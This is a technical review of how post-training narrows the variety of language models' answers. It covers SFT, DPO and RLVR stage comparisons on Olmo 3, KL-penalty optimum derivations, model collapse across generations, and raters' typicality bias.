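Asked 100 times to name a well-known physicist, Gemini 3 Flash gave the same name every time, the least variety of the ten models. When each request excluded the earlier names, it gave 97 different names, the most of any model. Qwen 2.5 did the opposite, giving the most names in the first test and the fewest in the second. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two counts is about −0.5, which could easily be chance with so few models. Still, the table shows that the number of names a model gives by default doesn't measure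 what it knows.

The columns also differ in the number of requests. With ten answers each way, the average was 2.9 different people by default and 7.8 with exclusions. Users can also get this variety without listing exclusions. Asking "Can you suggest a different person?" nine times in one conversation produced an average of 8.2 people. Raising the temperature did little to increase variety for Gemini 3, because it changed the prose more than the choice of person.

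Kirsten and colleagues treat the result of the exclusion test as an approximate upper limit on what a model can produce, but it is sometimes far too low. GPT-4o wrote about 21 different poets in 100 ordinary stories and only one when the requests excluded earlier names. The same test produced 87 poets when GPT-4o wrote short biographies, so it knows more than one. The test requires a model to follow a growing list of instructions as well as remember names, and 22% of all requests failed to add a name, mostly because the model repeated someone on the list. Low scores for the small Qwen models may partly reflect difficulty following the list, although 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5 were also invalid for the profession.

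In four of the five model families in the table, the newer model gave fewer names by default than the older one. The drop is clear for Gemini and Llama and within or near the margin of error for GPT and Qwen. It may be compatible with the finding that newer models make more diverse claims, because the two studies used different tasks. Wright and colleagues fixed the topic and counted the model's claims about it, whereas Kirsten and colleagues let the model choose the topic. A newer model might write about Einstein every time but include more facts about him.

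Together, the ten models named only 2% of the composers and 24% of the women philosophers on Wikipedia's lists. These percentages are weak evidence of lost knowledge, because the composer list has 4,983 entries and a model asked for a well-known composer has good reason to leave most of them out.

For the second test, Kirsten and colleagues collected ten proofs from every model for each of nine mathematical problems that have several known proofs. When asked to show that there are infinitely many primes, models repeatedly gave Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs. For Fermat's little theorem, the Gemini models used induction, while the GPT models used Euler's theorem. The researchers did not ask for alternative proofs, so the test can't show whether the models could have produced them. The result for names may not apply to proofs, because a model may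 still be unable to write out an unusual proof correctly even if its training data described it.

### The theory of validity and breadth

A branch of learning theory offers a reason why a system that avoids errors might miss valid answers. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, build on generation in the limit, a model that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. In this model, a "language" is any infinite set of strings, and it can represent all the valid answers to a prompt. An opponent secretly picks one language from a collection that the algorithm knows, then reveals that language's strings one at a time and must eventually reveal them all. After each string, the algorithm outputs one that the opponent has not yet shown.

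The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, it outputs only valid strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is possible for any countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered first, second, third and so on. The result was surprising because Angluin had shown in 1980 that identifying the language the opponent picked is often impossible.

For a simple example, suppose the opponent chooses a valid set that is either all integers or all integers from some cut-off upwards, such as −5 and above. The cut-off is never higher than 0. An algorithm that outputs only positive integers is then always right, but it never outputs a negative integer, even when all of them are valid.

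Breadth requires that the algorithm also cover the valid set. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas used a strict version, in which the algorithm must eventually be able to output every unseen valid string and nothing else. They proved that no algorithm can achieve both validity and this full breadth if it is given only valid examples, the languages in the collection cannot be identified from such examples, and there is a procedure for deciding whether the algorithm could output a given string. The result covers next-token predictors.

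The whole-number case shows why. The opponent starts by revealing numbers from 0 upwards. To achieve full breadth if the cut-off is 0, the algorithm must at some point limit itself to numbers from 0 upwards. The opponent then reveals −1 and continues as if the cut-off were −1, until the algorithm limits itself to numbers from −1 upwards. The opponent keeps lowering the cut-off in this way forever, and so eventually reveals every whole number. All of them were valid from the start, so the algorithm excluded valid numbers infinitely many times.

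Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that the conflict disappears for any countable collection if the algorithm receives invalid examples labelled as such. Feedback on bad answers in post-training provides similar information, so the theorem gives no general reason to expect post-training to narrow a model.

Kleinberg and Wei replaced full breadth with a weaker goal. They put the valid strings in a fixed order and measure the share of the first n that the algorithm ever outputs in an infinite run. The lower density is the lowest level this share keeps returning to as n grows. Their later algorithm achieves a lower density of at least 1/2 for every countable collection while making only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the opponent may reveal the other half of the strings before the algorithm outputs them.

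This only partly solves the problem, because an algorithm can have positive density and still omit an entire category of outputs. Suppose the algorithm always outputs the smallest positive integer that neither side has used. The opponent reveals one number per turn, so the algorithm outputs at least about half of the positive integers. If the integers are ordered 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, its output has a density of at least 1/4 but includes no negative numbers.

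Allowing errors does not always increase breadth either. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection for which an algorithm can be valid in the limit, but only with a density of zero, and prove that allowing any amount of error does not raise the density. Their collection has to be uncountable, because Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm works for every countable one.

None of these theorems implies that a larger or better-informed language model will be narrower. They concern an opponent who may choose the worst possible order of examples, and they have no term for model size or the number of facts learned. They also do not account for how often each string appears. A model that answers "oak" 97% of the time and every other tree occasionally has full breadth in the strict sense, although most users would see only oak. Because outputs are counted as strings, two wordings of one fact are two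 different outputs.

### What a direct test would need

None of the experiments above changes what a model knows while holding its size and post-training fixed. For a cleaner comparison, researchers could continue pretraining one copy of a base model on extra factual text and another on the same amount of unrelated text, give both the same post-training, and compare the variety among their correct answers.

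Fine-tuning for factual accuracy could make a model drop obscure true answers along with false ones, because models are usually less certain of obscure facts than of famous ones. Rewarding correct recall carries a similar risk. If Einstein and a lesser-known physicist earn the same reward when correct, the model does best by giving the name it is more likely to get right. Testing either prediction requires measuring the same model before and after training.

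The closest evidence comes from ClimateGPT, which its developers fine-tuned to answer climate questions. Peter and colleagues found that its answers were more varied than those of the general-purpose post-trained models, and that its mix of topics was closer to that of the base models. This is evidence against the idea that specialist knowledge must narrow a model's answers. However, the researchers did not compare ClimateGPT with the model its developers started from, so the variety could come from its climate training, from lighter post-training or from the original model.

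## Fine-tuning data and the stage at which diversity is lost

A model that learns its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples well produces outputs about as varied as those examples. Many SFT examples now come from other language models, called teachers, and training on them is called distillation. If a teacher solves a kind of problem the same way every time, its examples show the student model only that method.

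This follows because SFT minimises cross-entropy, the average of −ln q over the tokens in the examples, where q is the probability the model gave each token. Suppose the answer to "Name a tree" is oak in 60% of the examples and maple in 40%. A model that matches this split has a loss of 0.67. A model that gives oak 97% and maple 3% has a loss of 1.42, because its loss on each maple example is 3.5. Training therefore pushes the model towards the 60–40 split. But if a teacher wrote the examples and the answer is oak in 97% of them, the student with the lowest loss also answers oak 97% of the time.

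Using more teachers makes a student model's answers more diverse only if the teachers' answers differ. If ten teachers all output "oak", the student will be as narrow as if it had learned from one. Students of the same teacher will also tend to give similar answers.

### Three branches from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3 to find the stage at which diversity disappears. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, three stages each of the Think and Instruct branches, and six RL-Zero models. Each version answered every prompt 16 times across 15 tasks covering summaries, code, mathematics, instructions, stories and questions about values. Most tasks had about 500 prompts. The team removed the reasoning traces and compared only the final answers.

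The Think branch's SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct branch's SFT stage used about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, from a wider range of sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

The table shows how embedding diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity and averaged over the 15 tasks.

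| Branch | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

Almost all of Think's loss came at SFT, where diversity fell by 45% to 80% depending on the task. Instruct lost much of its diversity later, at DPO. On competition algebra, for example, its diversity fell 10% at SFT and another 42% at DPO. Some averages depend heavily on one task. On school-level word problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21% of the base level and RLVR then cut it by 37%. Without that task, Instruct's average loss at RLVR would be about 2% instead of 5%.

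Two features of the test could have distorted these figures, but probably not by much. The low sampling temperature reduced the base model's diversity by 11% on average, far less than the loss at SFT. Six of the benchmarks also shared text with the training data, but the results on the other nine followed the same pattern.

### Why RL-Zero stayed varied

RL-Zero kept its variety but produced much lower-quality answers than Think and Instruct. Its six models solved 50% to 61% of the word problems on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. The base model solved 56%, so RL-Zero hardly improved on it. RL-Zero may have stayed as varied as the base model on most of these tasks because its training changed so little.

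After extended training on code, one RL-Zero model solved 66.5% of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, compared with 1.6% for the base model. Karouzos and colleagues used a code embedding model to measure how much its correct programs differed from one another. It scored 0.124, almost the same as Think's 0.126 and below the base model's 0.168. A comparison of program structure showed a smaller drop from the base model, from 0.590 to 0.576, while Think scored 0.531. These results suggest that RL-Zero can also lose variety on tasks where it learns a lot, but the evidence is weak because the base model's scores rest on few correct programs.

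The type of reward also seemed to affect diversity. On average, the model trained with rewards for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while the code-reward model with less training kept 88%. Part of that gap comes from a single code-reading task, on which the instruction model's diversity doubled.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Some of the lost diversity came from wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that narrowing among correct answers made up 57% to 64% of the loss on the three mathematics tasks, although their table implies about 70% for the final Think model. On HumanEval they put the share below 10%. Their text and table also disagree on short Python problems and formatting rules, so the exact shares are uncertain.

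The HumanEval figure is especially uncertain because the base model gave so few correct answers to compare. Its accuracy is 1.6% in one of the paper's tables and 18% in another. The broad difference between tasks is still plausible, because a base model that usually writes broken programs makes many errors that training can remove, whereas one that follows a formatting rule nearly half the time already gives many acceptable answers.

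There is no such check for stories. The effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 with the base model to 2.6 with both Think and Instruct. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the trained models' stories won about 97% of comparisons with the base model's. The trained models are probably the better choice for generating a single story, but may not be for generating sixteen different ones.

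### Questions about values

Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that two teachers can't represent the range of perspectives needed for such topics.

Their results give this explanation only limited support. Instruct learned from more sources but also lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, with 65 of those 78 points lost by the end of SFT. Think lost slightly more, 80%, on one-sentence news summaries, where differences in values should matter much less. A narrow set of teachers may have contributed, but the loss on PRISM was not unusual enough to need an explanation specific to values.

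The two branches did differ in how often their answers contradicted each other. On the NLI measure, where scores above 1 mean more contradiction than agreement, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers had become similar in content but still sometimes contradicted each other. These contradictions may reflect incoherence rather than a range of views. The team did not identify which views had disappeared.

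### When the most common answer is wrong

A narrow model gains little from majority voting, which means sampling several answers and returning the most common one. On the word problems, voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had less room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. On competition algebra, the RL-Zero model with mathematics rewards and Think without its reasoning both answered about 49% of problems correctly. Voting added 15 percentage points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for Think. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse as Think's.

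Voting can also lower a model's accuracy. If each sample has a 30% chance of being correct and all the wrong samples agree, a majority vote over 15 samples is right only 5% of the time. Voting lowered Think's score from 8.6% to 6.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as a collapsed model amplifying an error. But voting also lowered the base model's score, from 10.0% to 8.6%, even though its answers were much more varied. Voting does harm whenever the misconception is the most common answer.

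The share of questions for which at least one of the 16 samples was correct fell from 28.5% for the base model to 19.3% for Think, which is a clearer sign of loss. On these questions, training removed some true but less common answers and left misconceptions in place. The researchers did not survey people, so the result can't show that the remaining answers match those of any particular majority.

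### Summaries without reasoning

When the team suppressed Think's reasoning, accuracy fell and diversity did not recover on most tasks. The paper's table shows a clear rise in diversity on all three summarisation tasks, although the paper reports no recovery on any task. The last two columns below give the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary.

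| Source text | Base diversity | Think diversity | Think diversity, no reasoning | Think preferred | Think preferred, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| BBC articles (one-sentence summaries) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

When the model summarized Reddit posts, suppressing its reasoning restored more than four-fifths of the lost diversity. Quality also fell sharply, so poor summaries may account for much of the added diversity. The team did not measure diversity among the good summaries. The finding that the loss is in the model's weights therefore holds better for the other 12 tasks than for summaries.

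### Whether the data caused the difference

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to their training data, since both branches went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. But the data differ in more than the number of teachers. Instruct's examples leave out reasoning traces and add calls to outside software, and its preference data include longer conversations and comparisons that a GPT model judged. Any of these differences could have changed Instruct's diversity.

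The starting points also differ, because Instruct's SFT stage began with the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. The −38% figure compares Instruct with the base model. Instruct's fine-tuning raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level, so the full sequence of changes for Instruct is −62, +24, −23 and −5.

One round of SFT removed diversity, and another restored some of it. Part of the recovery was real variety, because diversity among correct answers to competition algebra rose from 0.051 to 0.110. But accuracy fell from 76% to 56%, so the two scores cover different sets of correct answers. Broader data sources could explain the recovery, but the researchers acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model on almost any different data could also explain it. Diversity fell further on formatting tasks and on WildBench, a set of real user requests.

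The finished models also give little support to the advice that developers should use more teachers. Instruct ended slightly less diverse than Think on average, and Think was more diverse on 11 of the 15 tasks. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affect when and how sharply diversity falls, but not its final level. Later preference training may remove whatever variety broader examples had preserved.

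To isolate the effect of the teachers, researchers would need to fine-tune copies of one base model on the same prompts, with the same number of answers from one, two or ten teachers. They would also need to measure how varied the teachers' answers are. Without that measurement, they can't tell whether Think became less varied than its teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, or matched them. The existing results cover only one model size. They also cover only final answers, so they may miss differences in how a model reaches the same answer.

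### Fine-tuning towards a target from either side

Fine-tuning on people's answers makes it possible to compare a model with its target directly. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, start from the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

C(p) = Σ p²

They divide the model's collision probability by that of the target, meaning the group of people or the process that produced the examples. A ratio of 1 means the two are equally diverse, a ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion, where the model's answers are more varied than the target's. If the target's answers name four trees in the proportions 40, 30, 20 and 10%, its collision probability is 0.30. A model that answers "oak" 97% of the time has a collision probability of 0.94 and a ratio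 of about 3.1.

Training on a small sample can push the ratio either way. The expected ratio R over many training runs is

E[R] = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(p)

Variance measures how much the learned probabilities change from run to run. Bias is the average learned distribution minus the target. Neither variance nor squared bias can be negative, so both add to collapse. Alignment is twice the sum, over all answers, of target probability times bias. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to the target's common answers.

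Suppose people choose two answers equally often and a model copies the proportions in 10 random examples. Those proportions will be right on average, but a single set of examples might split 7 to 3, and an uneven split makes two of the model's answers more likely to match. The expected ratio of the model's match probability to people's is 1.1, a slight collapse that comes entirely from variance. If the model instead spreads its probability evenly over ten answers, including the two people use, the negative alignment term outweighs the squared bias and the ratio is 0.2.

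Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most √KL, where KL is the model's cross-entropy minus the lowest cross-entropy that any model could reach on the target. A model that fits its target perfectly is therefore exactly as diverse as the target.

The guarantee can be weak when the fit is imperfect. If the target has 100 equally common answers and KL is 0.01, the model could still be as narrow as one with about nine answers. KL also adds up over the tokens of an answer, so the bound may rule out nothing for long answers. An average excess of 0.01 per token over 500 tokens gives a total of 5 and a bound of 2.2, although the gap can never exceed 1.

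### Results with people's answers and programs

Experiments by Skobelev and colleagues support the idea that SFT can correct errors in either direction. The team fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large social surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group, such as people of a certain age and region, and listed the possible answers to a survey question. The team compared the model's probabilities for those options with how people in the group had answered.

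Before fine-tuning, three of the four models were too narrow on every survey, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to 1 but got worse after fine-tuning on a small number of examples, and its ratio on an American survey rose to 2.22. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

For code, the team used Python programs that people had submitted as solutions to programming problems and compared the programs' structure. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models were more varied than people and the two Gemma models were less varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. After fine-tuning on the full dataset, all four medians moved closer to 1, the human level.

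A ratio near 1 doesn't mean a model gives the right mix of answers. The medians also hide differences between questions. The models learned from many people's answers to tasks like those in the test, whereas a general assistant has to answer many kinds of prompt and may learn from only a few teachers.

The results still count against the idea that SFT inevitably causes collapse. They make it plausible that narrow examples made Think narrow, but they can't confirm this because none of the targets was a teacher model. They also show that a base model's diversity is an imperfect standard, because if a base model is more varied than people are, losing some of that variety brings it closer to them.

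### Training on machine-made text over many generations

Distillation usually involves one step, from teacher to student. When each new model learns from the output of the one before it, small losses of diversity can build up into model collapse. If a rare answer makes up 1% of a model's output and the next model is trained on 100 examples of that output, there is a 37% chance that the answer doesn't appear in any of them. If the new model never learns the answer and all later training text comes from that line of models, the answer is permanently lost.

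Shumailov and colleagues analysed this process in 2024, using a bell curve in place of a language model. In each round, a program fits a curve to a set of points, draws new points from the curve and discards the old ones. Over enough rounds, the curve's variance shrinks to zero and its centre drifts away from the original data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates this result. With 200 points per round, a rough calculation suggests that the variance typically halves only about every 140 rounds.

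This result depends on discarding the old data. Kazdan and colleagues studied the case where each round adds its new points to all the earlier ones, including the original data. The variance does not vanish in that case. Under Qiao and colleagues' formula, it settles on average at about 98% of its original value with 100 points per round, and at 84% with 10. A growing web that keeps its human-written text is closer to this case than to complete replacement.

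Filtering generated examples can bring the collapse back, though researchers often recommend it to remove poor ones. Qiao and colleagues prove that if every round keeps only the new points closest to a single ideal point, the variance falls towards zero even when all the older data remain. They are mainly concerned with hospitals and banks that judge generated data against their own small and unrepresentative records. The proof relies on normal distributions and a single ideal point, so it doesn't predict how fast a language model would lose diversity.

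The same kind of selection occurs in fine-tuning when developers keep only the highest-scoring answers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 partly on such answers. This may have made its training examples less varied, although it was not the repeated process described in the proof.

### Several models that learn from each other

Most work on model collapse studies a single model, although real models learn from text written by many different models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. The models in a group started as identical copies, and each then trained on a separate share of the same Wikipedia text. In every later round, each model trained on an equal share of the group's pooled and shuffled output.

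Hodel and West measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, on real Wikipedia text. A lower perplexity means that a model predicts the text better. The single model did best at first because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started poorly and improved. Averaged over ten rounds, the group of four did best for both model families tested, OPT and GPT-2. With a larger OPT model (350 million parameters instead of 125 million), the group of 16 did best.

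Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round also reduced the damage, especially for the single model. It had little effect on which group size did best.

Hodel and West think the benefit arises partly because each model learns from text that reflects what the others know, and partly because dividing the text gives each model less poor-quality data to train on. Their further tests suggest that the amount of data alone can't explain the results. The experiment shows that a group can stay better at predicting real text, as measured by perplexity, but not that its members give more varied answers to the same prompt. The models are also tiny by current standards.

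## Rewards from human preferences and the alignment tax

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model a set of answers to match, so a model that fits its examples perfectly is exactly as varied as they are. Preference training instead raises the probability of answers that people prefer, and only the KL penalty limits how far it rises. With commonly used penalties, the model that best meets the training objective can give very little variety, even when raters were almost evenly split.

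### The distribution that preference training aims for

Developers first turn the raters' choices into a reward. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every answer a score r and assumes that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If a share p of raters prefers A, the fitted gap between the scores is ln(p/(1 − p)). An even split gives a gap of 0, a 55–45 split gives about 0.20, and an 80–20 split gives about 1.39.

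Reinforcement learning then looks for the distribution π over answers that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y, and β is the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer.

To find the optimum with the penalty, multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β) and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

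G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Rearranging this gives r(y) = β ln[G(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. When this replaces r in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/G(y)]

The first term is the same for every π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and G, which is 0 when the two are equal and positive otherwise. So the optimal π is G, which is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), normalised.

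DPO has the same optimum. It substitutes the rearranged expression for r into the Bradley–Terry formula, replacing G with the model being trained. Z cancels because it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so the model's own probabilities can replace the scores.

Here a large β means a strong penalty, but some papers use β for the inverse of this weight, as physicists do for inverse temperature. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the same optimum but writes the weight as τ.

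### A narrow majority becomes a near certainty

Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B, that the reference model gives equally often, and 55% of raters prefer A. The reward gap is about 0.20, so at the optimum, A is exp(0.20/β) times as likely as B. At β = 1, the model gives A 55% of the time, which matches the raters. At β = 0.1 it gives A about 88% of the time, and at β = 0.05 about 98%.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule for two answers. If a share p of raters prefers answer y, then at the optimum

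π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

They report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

An answer can get most of the probability even if only a minority of people like it best. Slocum and colleagues extend the rule to more than two answers, with p as the share of people who like an answer best. They assume that a single set of scores can describe everyone's choices. If three answers start out equally likely and are the favourites of 40%, 30% and 30% of people, the first gets about 90% of the probability at β = 0.1.

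The result also depends on how often the reference model gives each answer. If it gives A 20% of the time and 55% of raters prefer A, the trained model gives A 65% of the time at β = 0.1 but 23% at β = 1. The most common answer after training may therefore be the one most raters prefer or the one the reference model gave most often, depending on β.

Real models can differ from this optimum. Developers often stop training early, which would usually leave a model closer to where it started. The size of the rewards also matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If a dataset records only one rater's choice for a pair, the observed split is 100 to 0 and the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. Then, whatever the value of β, only limits on how closely the model can fit individual pairs prevent total collapse.

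Slocum and colleagues apply the argument to wording too. They argue that even if people only slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the optimal policy uses it nearly every time. This depends on β and the strength of the preference. If the reference model uses both words equally often and people prefer one by 51 to 49, the optimal policy uses that word 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. If people are evenly split, the policy keeps the reference model's proportions.

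Sharpening is useful when raters disagree because of mistakes. In HH-RLHF, a public set of preference comparisons, raters disagree about 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random noise. If most raters correctly identify the better answer, following the majority filters out the errors of the rest. But we can't tell from the comparisons alone whether raters disagree because they were careless or because they want different things.

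In some of their experiments, the team applied DPO, with β = 0.1, to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already gone through SFT. They tested it on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. Calibration was clearly worse after DPO, as one would expect if training had made the model put too much probability on its top option.

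The team also asked a Mistral model trained with DPO on HH-RLHF to write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. It often reused the same doctor's name and family relationship. The comparison didn't include the model before DPO, so it can't show how much of this repetition DPO added.

### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty causes mode collapse or prevents it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* offers a proof that it prevents collapse. Because exp(r/β) is never zero, any answer with nonzero probability in the reference model also has nonzero probability at the optimum. The proof is correct, but it only shows that answers don't disappear completely. In the 80–20 example, the less popular answer has a probability of about one in a million, so almost no user would see it.

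Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty, which they split into two parts:

−KL = −Σ π(y) ln π(y) + Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y)

The first part, the entropy of the model's answers, rewards variety. The second rewards answers that have a high probability under the reference model. The weight β controls both, so a developer who lowers it to let the model move away from the reference also weakens the reward for variety.

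*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reward term instead. Maximising average reward favours putting all probability on the best answer, and the KL penalty only counteracts this tendency.

The optimum supports this last account. The distribution moves towards the single best answer as β shrinks and towards the reference model as β grows. Slocum and colleagues are still right that the penalty is a clumsy way to protect variety, because it protects only as much variety as the reference model has. The reference model is often the output of SFT, and if SFT has already narrowed its distribution, as happened with Olmo 3 Think, a stronger penalty keeps the trained model close to that narrow distribution.

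### Why the direction of the penalty matters less than expected

Another common explanation for the loss of diversity is the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, while forward KL averages over the reference model's answers and equals Σ π_ref(y) ln[π_ref(y)/π(y)]. When a single bell curve is fit to data with two peaks, reverse KL tends to place the curve on one peak, and forward KL stretches it across both. Many people have therefore expected forward KL to preserve diversity.

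GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this intuition doesn't carry over to language models. A bell curve can't match both peaks because it has only one, whereas a language model is flexible enough to reproduce both. The result then depends on whether the target distribution, the one that perfect training would reach, has several peaks. They call a target multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and show that common settings specify a target that isn't multimodal.

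Their main tool is the ratio between the probabilities of two answers at the optimum, which follows directly from the formula for G:

ln[G(y₁)/G(y₂)] = ln[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

If the two answers are equally likely in the reference model, their relative probability depends only on the reward term. GX-Chen and colleagues give β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer exp(100), or more than 10⁴³, times as likely, so the other answer may never appear even if it is almost as good.

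If the rewards are equal, the reward term disappears and β no longer matters. An answer that was 100 times as likely as another before training is still 100 times as likely at the optimum. This is usual in RLVR, where every correct answer earns the same reward. The single peak then comes from the reference model, and training doesn't correct it. The ideal optimum keeps the proportions among correct answers, which explains why rare ones don't become more common relative to familiar ones, but not why correct answers would become less varied than before.

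When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, which answer is more likely depends on β. In one of the team's simulations, a familiar answer had a reward of 0.75 and an unfamiliar one had a reward of 1, and the reference model gave the familiar one about 6.7 times as often. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely only at β ≈ 0.13, and in the simulation the unfamiliar answer did become the more common one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. The formula also predicts that the unfamiliar answer takes more than nine-tenths of their combined probability when β is below about 0.06. As β rises above 0.13, the ratio moves back towards the reference model's 6.7 to 1 in favour of the familiar answer.

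A forward KL penalty leads to a different target:

G_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows how often the optimal model gives A in the 55–45 example under each formula.

| β | Reverse KL (usual) | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 81% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 89% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9999% | 98% |

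Forward KL slows the narrowing considerably but doesn't stop it. Like reverse KL, it leaves the proportions of equally rewarded answers unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, a reinforcement learning method popular for reasoning, may in effect have used the forward penalty by accident. In the final version of their paper, published in 2026, they still conclude that both KL directions tend to concentrate the target on a single high-reward region.

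Like the two-answer rule, this result describes the outcome of perfect training, which actual training may not reach. But if the objective has a narrow solution, better algorithms, more computing power and cleaner data can't restore variety. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the rewards to preserve diversity.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

The optimum greatly amplifies any consistent lean in the raters' choices. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), named after the prompting method it proposes, points to one such lean, typicality bias, which is a tendency to prefer familiar and conventional text even when the alternative is equally good. It explains this bias with findings from psychology that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

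To model this, the researchers use a base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical an answer is, and add it to the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The full version also has a noise term, which cancels at the optimum. With this reward, and the base model as the reference, the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

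If several answers are equally useful, only the first factor separates them. Its exponent is above 1 whenever α is positive, so the answers the base model already favoured become more dominant. Typicality then breaks the tie, which matters most for requests such as jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and found that the answer with the higher average log-probability per token tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a margin of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of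 being rated more helpful.

The effect on a model is harder to judge. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, which would turn a 60–40 split between two equally useful answers into 94–6. But the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the estimate of α comes from the average per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the exponent would be only about 1.06, and the split would hardly change. At β = 0.01, the split would be about 65–35. If the estimate also applies to short answers, typicality bias could greatly reduce the diversity of one-word replies but have much less effect on its own on long stories.

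Two answers with the same correctness score can also differ in how clear or well organised they are. A base model trained on a great deal of edited text may assign a higher probability to the better-written one. Part of what the test measures as bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing.

A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* used 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. Five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This test didn't hold correctness constant, so the preferred answers may have been better. The rate was lowest on human comparisons of summaries, at 52% to 56%. It was 58% to 60% on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 made the judgments, so human psychology can't fully explain the lean towards typical text. Replacing human raters with a language model may not remove it.

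Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove the bias toward conventional answers either. Skobelev and colleagues point out that people prefer such answers, so a reward model that estimated their preferences perfectly would reproduce the bias.

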